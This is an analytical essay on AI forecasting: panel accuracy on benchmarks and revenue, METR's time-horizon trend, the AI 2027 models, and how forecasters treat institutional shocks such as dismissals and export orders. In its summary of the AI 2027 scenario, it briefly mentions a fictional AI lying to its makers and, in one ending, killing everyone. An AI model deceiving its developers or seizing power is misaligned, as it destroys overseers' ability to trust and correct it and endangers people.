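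The no-change formula scored well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. For institutional shocks, the formula always forecasts a 0% chance, so an average score over questions where nothing happened can't show whether anyone can predict a shock.

The AI Digest participants, who were forecasting only a year ahead, did much better on benchmarks. Where the table gives two starting values, the second includes results for o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

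| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
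| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecast was off partly because participants wrongly expected companies to avoid scrutiny by not reporting high scores on a hacking test.

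Timing also helped most of the participants. According to the AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the o3 announcement. They had already seen the FrontierMath record jump from 2% to 24%, so they didn't have to predict that jump, which was the hardest part of that year's forecast.

LEAP's longer forecasts will take years to score, but two already look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier leading models had each solved one.

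The next spring, the panellists forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

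### Accuracy on money and risk ratings

The AI Digest participants missed revenue by far more than any benchmark. The figure was annualised, meaning the current rate of revenue expressed per year. Part of the error came from the survey itself, because the starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applied to the later figure, that gives:

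3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $21.8 billion

If participants were projecting a growth rate, the outdated figure accounts for about $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose by a factor of almost 4.8. Even people who expected human-level machines within about five years did not expect customers to pay so much so soon.

Their forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings are the nearest these projects have come to a scored institutional question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2023 rated the company's models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. AI Digest asked whether each rating would rise during 2025. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score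 of:

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²)/3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. The error on weapons was mostly technical, because participants doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. But some also expected OpenAI to under-report the danger, the same mistake they made with Cybench.

### How a company can void a forecast

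The fourth rating covered persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs. The median participant gave a 40% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so AI Digest could not score the forecast.

Dropping a question in this way changes what the forecast meant. Suppose a participant had thought there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would keep the category, and a 40% chance that the rating would rise if it did. If removal voids the question, the right answer is 40%. If removal counts as No, the right answer is:

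0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32

Voiding therefore rewards people only for forecasting what happens if the institution stays as it is. The participant also saw a 20% chance that OpenAI would drop the category, and was right to take that possibility seriously, but received no credit for it.

Voiding can also bias the remaining scores. Suppose a company's models have a 40% chance of reaching the high level, and the company scraps the category in half the cases where they reach it and a quarter of the cases where they don't. Out of 100 cases, 20 would end in a high rating, 45 would end without one, and 35 would be void. Only 31% of the scored cases would be Yes, so a forecaster who correctly said 40% would appear overconfident. There is no evidence that OpenAI removed persuasion for this reason, but the same problem arises whenever a company controls the measure others use to judge it.

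AI Digest had to void one of its eleven questions within a year because OpenAI changed its own rules. The voided question is still a useful record of that change, but AI Digest could have avoided the loss by also asking whether OpenAI would still be rating persuasion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's published framework would have settled the answer.

Murphy and colleagues planned for a related problem. If Epoch AI stops reporting credible FrontierMath results, for example, the institute will settle LEAP's question with the help of outside experts. Someone else can measure a test score, but nobody outside OpenAI could have supplied the missing rating, because that question was about OpenAI's own decision.

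### A government order two days too late

In Wave 9, LEAP's organisers asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answer as a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

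The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so the institute has not scored the forecast. The order was still a sudden change in what a government let a developer do. If the question had been worded differently, it would have resolved within two days and been the panel's first institutional question to do so.

A resolved question would still have told readers little about timing. If the 25% covered the period to the end of 2028 and the experts saw the risk as constant, the chance for any one month was:

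1 − 0.75^(1/31) ≈ 0.009

That is just under 1%. The experts had good reason to think that governments would start restricting models, but no way to identify June.

In their written reasons, panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. They named the EU powers as the earliest plausible trigger. The US government issued the order two months before that date, under export-control rules. Even the panellists most alert to government action had focused on a scheduled legal date, which is natural when the alternative is predicting an unannounced decision by a few officials.

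### Automated forecasters

AI forecasting systems could in principle cover far more questions than a paid panel and update their forecasts hourly. Their overall accuracy has improved quickly. In LEAP's Wave 5, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster baseline by 2028 on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasts. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

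Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the reservations that panellists gave with those dates. Many ForecastBench questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where software has an advantage because it can process long records. The human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024, and new AI systems can try to beat it every two weeks, so one may eventually succeed by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a reason to stress these points, but the panellists had raised them in their own written answers. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, argues that when data are sparse "machines are backward looking by definition".

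Hatch's argument also applies to people. Before OpenAI's board acted in 2023, human forecasters had no better data than a machine would have had. Once a crisis had begun, a machine might do better than people by reading every report within seconds, or worse by relying on a false one. Only a test on such events could show which forecasts more accurately.

The main forecasting tests so far do not score sudden institutional shocks separately. Metaculus has compared teams of professional forecasters with teams of the best bots, and the professionals won in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Like ForecastBench, these contests combine scores from questions on many subjects, so a bot could miss every sudden dismissal or government order and still do well.

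A more relevant comparison is *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It sets forecasts by three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) beside those of Metaculus users and, for six events, a panel of experts. The group displays annulled questions along with resolved ones, so the record still shows when a change has spoiled a question.

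The dates make this a poor comparison between people and machines. Mantic produced its forecasts on 16 June, the experts' survey ended on 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so Metaculus users had 56 more days of news than Mantic. This might not matter for slow changes, but a sudden event in those weeks would have made the people look far more accurate than the software. The events also concern American politics, not AI developers.

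Researchers can't make up for the lack of tests by asking models to forecast past crises. A model trained in 2026 has Altman's return in its training data, so its forecast for November 2023 would only test its memory. Automated forecasters would have to record their probabilities before the next shock, so someone must also write the questions before it happens.

### What can be scored and what matters

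Panel organisers have a good reason to prefer questions about benchmarks and revenues, whose answers are easier to check. Murphy and colleagues write detailed resolution rules so that participants all answer the same question and the organisers can check who was right. They still had to drop a question on AI in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways. A question about who controls a company is prone to the same problem, as the dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit showed.

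But an inability to score the answers can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP has asked questions without a checkable answer. Of the 18 items in its first three waves, three will never be resolved, including one on whether AI will affect society as much as electricity or the wheel did. Another three depend on what the panellists themselves say in 2030. Whether OpenAI will have the same chief executive in a year is easier to check than any of these.

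Other forecasters have shown that questions about institutions can have clear rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one on whether Microsoft would announce by the end of 2024 that it was closing or moving its AI research laboratory in China. In 2025 the initiative asked about new US export controls on advanced AI chips. *Long list of AI questions* calls the boundary between questions fit for a tournament and questions too hard to resolve "fairly arbitrary", and says it depends on the site, since Metaculus demands more rigour than Manifold.

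A better defence is that panels have a different purpose. Experts give LEAP about 40 minutes a month, so a question about a boardroom takes the place of one about jobs or medicine. Separately, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI to find questions, to be resolved by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The dismissal of one chief executive probably wouldn't change either group's estimate much, so by that standard it is sensible to leave it out.

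The defence is weaker for forecasts of the next few years. LEAP's definition of rapid progress describes what AI systems can do by 2030 and sets aside whether regulation would stop people from using them. That makes the question clearer, but a company or ministry that uses the answer for planning has to estimate the effect of regulation itself. Forecasting models that extrapolate capability similarly leave out events like the order of June 2026, which changed who could use two leading AI models without changing their capabilities.

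Experts are evidently willing to answer broader questions. For *Global Foresight 2036*, the Atlantic Council asked nearly 450 specialists in late 2025 about AI, war over Taiwan, the future of NATO and the decline of international institutions. The answers have a ten-year horizon, so they offer little help with sudden events, and most cannot be scored for a long time. An earlier project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started more practically, by sketching three scenarios for the AI industry and for tension between the United States and China, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*. Organisers who begin with scenarios like these are more likely to notice that they need questions about governments.

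The hardest objection to answer is that these events are rare. A question about whether one company's leader will be forced out, with a 3% chance of Yes, will nearly always resolve No and will hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones. Organisers can partly solve this by grouping companies. At the ordinary rate of forced exits, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of seven developers will lose its leader in a year. Five grouped questions of that kind, on events such as dismissals, changes of control and government bans, would together produce about one Yes a year. Scores would build up slowly, but a panel meant to run for years could collect them.

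Such questions would be useful mainly before a crisis. OpenAI's crisis lasted five days, while Wave 9 was open for more than three weeks, so a monthly panel could miss a crisis. Its members would also be of limited help with secret information. Twenty of LEAP's first 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, but Murphy and colleagues note that several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information. A panel can still provide estimates made in calm conditions. If the 2022 tournament had included a question on whether a leading AI developer would dismiss its chief executive within three years, researchers would now have up to 169 forecasts from before OpenAI's board acted.

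## How models of AI progress treat institutional shocks

The panels' questions were mostly about capability, and another group of forecasters works almost entirely from capability data. They measure what AI systems can do, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate when AI will reach some milestone, such as automating AI development. A war over Taiwan or a law limiting training would change those dates, but most of these forecasters mention such events only when listing what they assume will not happen.

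### METR's trend

The best-known curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times on each one becomes its length. METR then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

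Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on the update's new, harder tasks.

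The trend uses only models' release dates and test results, with no data on chips, staff, money or law. A forecaster who extends it therefore assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue. That assumption allows for some shocks, because the years since 2019 included export controls, lawsuits and a dismissed chief executive, and the trend already reflects the average effect of shocks like those. It does not allow for shocks worse than any in the data, such as a war that stopped the supply of advanced chips.

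The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons were less certain, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. This supports extending the trend line beyond 27 hours, provided that the pattern holds for tasks longer than those tested.

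A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks will change companies and governments less than we might expect from that figure.

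### AI 2027 and the models behind it

In AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the modelling behind the scenario's dates. They forecast when the leading company will have an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two models starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Its other inputs are the horizon such an AI would need, whether each doubling comes faster than the last, how much AI speeds up research along the way, the cost of running the models, and the gap between internal and public models.

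The forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe such as a nuclear war, "no government or self-imposed slowdown", and no significant disruption of supply chains. It makes no such assumption about the collapse of a single developer, which would matter less because the forecast covers whichever company is in the lead.

Lifland and Jurkovic then used their judgement to adjust their results for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. They asked three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to do the same.

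| Forecaster | Median, time-horizon model | Median, benchmark model | Median after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

The adjustments add one to three years, but readers can't infer from them how likely the forecasters thought a war or a ban was. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland recalls pushing the previous forecast later because of unknown unknowns, and is glad of it because the model turned out to be too fast. Geopolitics may have contributed very little to this adjustment.

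The scenario, unlike the model, includes many institutional events. China steals the leading model's weights, and the US government signs a contract with OpenBrain to gain more control over it. After evidence leaks that the AI has been lying to its makers, the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing. In the other, it slows down, and the government merges the country's leading AI projects under outside oversight, which is close to nationalisation. But these events are narrative choices, and the summary gives neither ending a probability. Most of them also take place in 2027, so it is too early to grade them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

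The newer AI Futures Model adds growth in computing power and staff, as well as AI's skill at choosing research directions, which the modelers call research taste. They expect limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy to slow progress. A chip embargo would affect the same inputs, but the model includes no event that suddenly changes them. Lifland again used his judgement to move the model's median later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible flaws in the model and a shortage of data.

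The group's 2026 updates followed the same pattern. Five weeks after the Pentagon announced its action against Anthropic, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecast dates earlier. The four reasons it lists all concern capability, including new test results and a shorter estimated doubling time. Leaving out the Pentagon's action was probably sound, since traders in a contract tracking Anthropic's value had also stopped worrying within days. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to anchor the model, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue. An order that stops foreigners from using a model would reduce its maker's revenue, and a forecaster extrapolating from that revenue could mistake the loss for slower technical progress.

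In the latest and most dramatic forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their main new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the report implied below 4%.

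So far, the large errors in these forecasts have come from the capability side, which the forecasters did model. A bug in the April 2025 benchmark model shifted its median by about nine months. In December 2025 the forecasters moved their date for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because of better modelling, and within a year they moved their forecasts much earlier again. These errors are a fair argument for working on the capability side first, but they don't justify reading the results as forecasts of what will happen if governments act.

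### Projections from computing power

A second family of models starts from the supply of computing power (compute). Epoch AI's GATE model estimates how much compute it would take to train human-level AI and how much sooner that would happen if AI research were automated. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give a date of 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* covers a possible technical slowdown, in which even millions of automated researchers make slow progress because they can't split the work into parallel pieces.

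Users can represent some shocks in these models by changing an input. An export ban or a blockade of Taiwan would slow the growth of compute, so a user can enter a lower growth rate. But the dismissal of a chief executive has no obvious effect on any of the inputs.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a lower figure would do. In their model, the time horizon depends on the compute used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute for both purposes grows half as fast, both sources of progress eventually slow by half:

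future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the growth of compute therefore doubles the doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

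The formula assumes that research is limited by compute, not by the number of researchers. If AI systems do more and more of the research, progress could speed up without extra compute. METR's report on Anthropic suggests this is already happening. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a runaway acceleration of this kind. They tested the theory on different sizes of two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line, with some levelling off at the top. They don't consider this decisive.

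| Model | Main inputs | Held constant or excluded | Where a shock could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon trend | Release dates and test results | Past growth rate continues | Nowhere |
| AI 2027 timelines model | Time horizon, its growth, AI's help with research | Catastrophe, deliberate slowdown, supply disruption | Caveat, then an adjustment by judgement |
| AI 2027 scenario | The storytellers' judgement | – | Events and a branch, without probabilities |
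| AI Futures Model | Compute, staff, coding ability, research taste | Deliberate slowdown | Caveat, or a user's own settings |
| METR's simpler model | Compute, algorithms, automation | Current growth rates | Caveat |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute | Past link between compute and horizon | A variable, if the shock changes compute |

### Did earlier shocks bend the trend?

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the obvious test. Its board dismissed Altman on 17 November, the same day a major US chip rule took effect. The rule, issued in October, tightened limits on selling AI chips to China. If either event had slowed progress at the frontier, the time horizon should have grown more slowly afterwards.

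In Kwa and colleagues' data, the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards, though the faster rate is based on few models. The 2026 estimates range from 3.6 to 4.5 months. A change in technique explains this acceleration much better than boardroom fights do. In 2024, companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers, and began to release models that reason at length before answering.

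Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found that progress had accelerated on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The technical change was large enough to hide any effect of the crisis or the chip rule.

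The likely effect of a crisis is also small compared with the noise. At a seven-month doubling time, a two-month delay leaves a model's horizon below trend by:

1 − 2^(−2/7) ≈ 0.18

A shortfall of 18% is smaller than the correction ErnestScribbler obtained by considering failed human attempts. Part of that correction would cancel out in a comparison between models, but a single release still can't reveal a two-month delay. Companies also train models for months before releasing them, so a crisis in November would affect releases at an unknown later date.

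OpenAI's own record is a little more informative because it doesn't include data from its rivals. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025. Both rose in roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale before, during and after the crisis. This is decent evidence that a crisis has no lasting effect on capability if it is resolved in five days and nearly all the staff stay. It doesn't show what would have happened if the 745 employees who threatened to leave had done so.

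The chip rule was meant to hold back Chinese developers, so its effect should appear in the gap between their models and the best American ones, rather than in the American frontier itself. METR has measured several Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, but warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Even a complete series would be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies can use stockpiled or smuggled chips and can train their models on the outputs of American ones. A narrow gap might mean that the controls don't work, or that they would work with better enforcement.

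A fair test of whether institutional shocks delay releases would compare the developers that a shock hit with those it missed, over a period chosen in advance. Because each developer makes only a few major releases a year, detecting a delay of a month or two would require data from several shocks.

Restrictions on release create a different problem, because METR measures public models. If a government stopped companies from releasing their best systems, the public trend would flatten while progress inside the companies continued. Mowshowitz notes that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking only at public data could see a single jump with no change in the pace of progress.

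### What the horizon can't show

A capability measure such as a 27-hour time horizon does not depend on who controls the model. Since 2023, OpenAI has changed who can overrule its chief executive, which dangers it checks for, and who receives its profits, and none of these changes appears on a capability chart.

AI 2027 illustrates the same point with higher stakes. Both of its endings lead to superintelligence, but in the race ending the AI kills everyone, while in the slowdown ending a small committee controls it and most people prosper. A forecast of the arrival date alone would barely distinguish the two endings.

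Anthropic makes a similar division in two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States tightens its controls on chips and on the copying of American models, and one in which it doesn't. It expects transformative AI by then in both, and the policy mainly affects whether democracies lead or Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic competes with those companies and would gain from the policy it favours, so its view of how much the controls matter deserves some caution.

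### One company or all of them

The strongest reason to leave company crises out of a frontier trend is that rivals keep working. The frontier is whatever the best developer has achieved, so a crisis at the leading company sets the frontier back by the length of the delay or by the company's lead over the runner-up, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and a crisis delays it by six. The runner-up takes first place, and the frontier is only two months behind where it would have been. That setback would be barely visible on METR's chart, although the former leader would now be four months behind the new one.

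Rivals can also take over much of a failing company's staff, funding and chip supply. Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023, and investors and chip suppliers would presumably turn to other companies.

This protection depends on the lead staying short. If AI now does much of the research at the leading company, and the best AI makes the fastest progress, the leader may pull away. METR's report found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, while Naam reads Google and OpenAI's internal data as showing a much smaller speedup. One possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead, in which case losing it would set the frontier back much more than losing the leader would have in 2023.

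Having several competing developers does not protect AI progress from a shock that affects them all. The leading American developers depend heavily on advanced chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and a national law would apply to all of them at once. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* describes a scenario in which China invades Taiwan in late 2026 and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Existing chips would keep working, so progress would slow before it stopped, but no competitor would have spare chips to make up the shortfall.

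### Adding shocks to the trend

The difference between the two kinds of shock shows up clearly in a simple calculation. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. From 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches that length in:

log₂(167/27) × 3.6 ≈ 2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months

Counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026, that is early September 2027.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis at the leading developer that delays the frontier by two months, and a 5% chance of an industry-wide shock that doubles the doubling time from the start. The two probabilities and the two-month delay are illustrative, and no source supports these exact values. The 10% is about four times the ordinary chance that one company forces out its chief executive in this period, to allow for other kinds of crisis. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, the doubling time doubles if compute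 grows half as fast.

With the industry-wide shock, the same 2.63 doublings take 18.9 months, a delay of 9.5 months. The expected delays are:

Crisis at the leader: 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 months

Industry-wide shock: 0.05 × 9.5 ≈ 0.5 months

If the two shocks are independent, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 85.5% | 9.5 |
| Crisis at the leader only | 9.5% | 11.5 |
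| Industry-wide shock only | 4.5% | 18.9 |
| Both | 0.5% | 20.9 |

The average rises from 9.5 to 10.1 months and the median doesn't change, but in one case out of twenty, the milestone slips from September 2027 to June 2028 or later. Someone who wants a single best date can ignore both shocks, but a government deciding how long a temporary law should last, or a company signing a two-year contract for chips, also needs to consider the late cases.

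Uncertainty about the trend is larger than either expected delay. If the doubling time is 10% longer than METR's estimate, the milestone comes almost a month later. If the doubling time returns to the seven months of the earlier period, the wait is 18.4 months, nearly the same as after the industry-wide shock. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the AI Futures Project, thought in December 2025 that progress was likely to return towards the slower pace because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. Someone looking only at the horizon in 2028 might not be able to tell a chip shortage from an ordinary technical slowdown.

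The result also depends on when the shock comes. If it is equally likely to come at any point in the 9.5 months, it slows only the progress that remains, and the expected delay falls from 0.5 to about 0.24 months. The expected delay is much larger for distant milestones, because there is more time for a shock to happen and more progress left for it to slow. With the same monthly risk and a permanent slowdown, a milestone that the trend puts five years away would have an expected delay of almost nine months. Leaving out institutional shocks therefore makes little difference when forecasters extend a trend by a few months, but a considerable difference when they forecast dates in the 2030s.

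The expected delay also depends on how severe the shock is. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI 2027 team for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" that would stretch the approach to superintelligence from one year to perhaps a decade. If the industry-wide shock were a treaty that made progress ten times slower, the 9.5 months would become nearly eight years. Even at a 5% probability, the expected delay would be more than four months.

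Some shocks could speed up progress. If a government merged its leading AI projects, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending, one team would have far more compute. But the possible gain is smaller than the possible loss. Halving the doubling time would bring the 167-hour milestone forward by 4.7 months, while doubling it would delay the milestone by 9.5 months.

### Forecasts that depend on a shock

To include a shock properly, a forecaster needs three numbers: the chance of the shock, the chance of reaching the milestone by a given date if it happens, and the same chance if it doesn't. They combine as follows:

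P(by date) = P(shock) × P(by date, given shock) + P(no shock) × P(by date, given no shock)

The published attempts supply different parts of this formula. Whitfill and colleagues estimate dates given a slowdown in compute, but not the probability of a slowdown. They take their slowdown from a company's budget plan, though they also built a website where users can enter any path for compute, including one with a sudden drop. Lifland and colleagues estimate dates assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. The plan for an international deal describes what its supporters want to happen but doesn't forecast that governments will agree to it.

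The available work on Taiwan is mostly narrative. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* explains how an invasion could delay AI but gives no probability for it. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* points out that China's leader, Xi Jinping, set 2027 as the date by which the army should be able to win a war for Taiwan. That deadline doesn't mean China plans to start a war that year. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers in the same year, so a forecast for 2027 that excludes war leaves out more than a remote possibility.

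Filling in the missing numbers can change a headline. Suppose "likely in 2027" means a 60% chance if there is no deliberate slowdown. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to push the milestone past the end of the year. Both figures are invented for the example. The overall chance is then:

0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

The milestone has gone from likely to slightly unlikely, although the technical forecast hasn't changed. Lifland and colleagues have good reason to publish the conditional figure, since they want companies to pause and are warning about what happens if they don't. But a reader who ignores the condition will misread their forecast.

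The three numbers are also connected. Governments are more likely to intervene when AI improves quickly, as in June 2026, when the United States restricted access to two of Anthropic's newest models. If so, a slowdown is most likely in the cases where the trend would otherwise produce the earliest dates. For example, a forecaster might see a 30% chance of very fast progress and a 10% overall chance of a slowdown. If all of that 10% falls within the fast cases, the chance of very fast progress without a slowdown is 20%. Treating the two as independent would give 27%.
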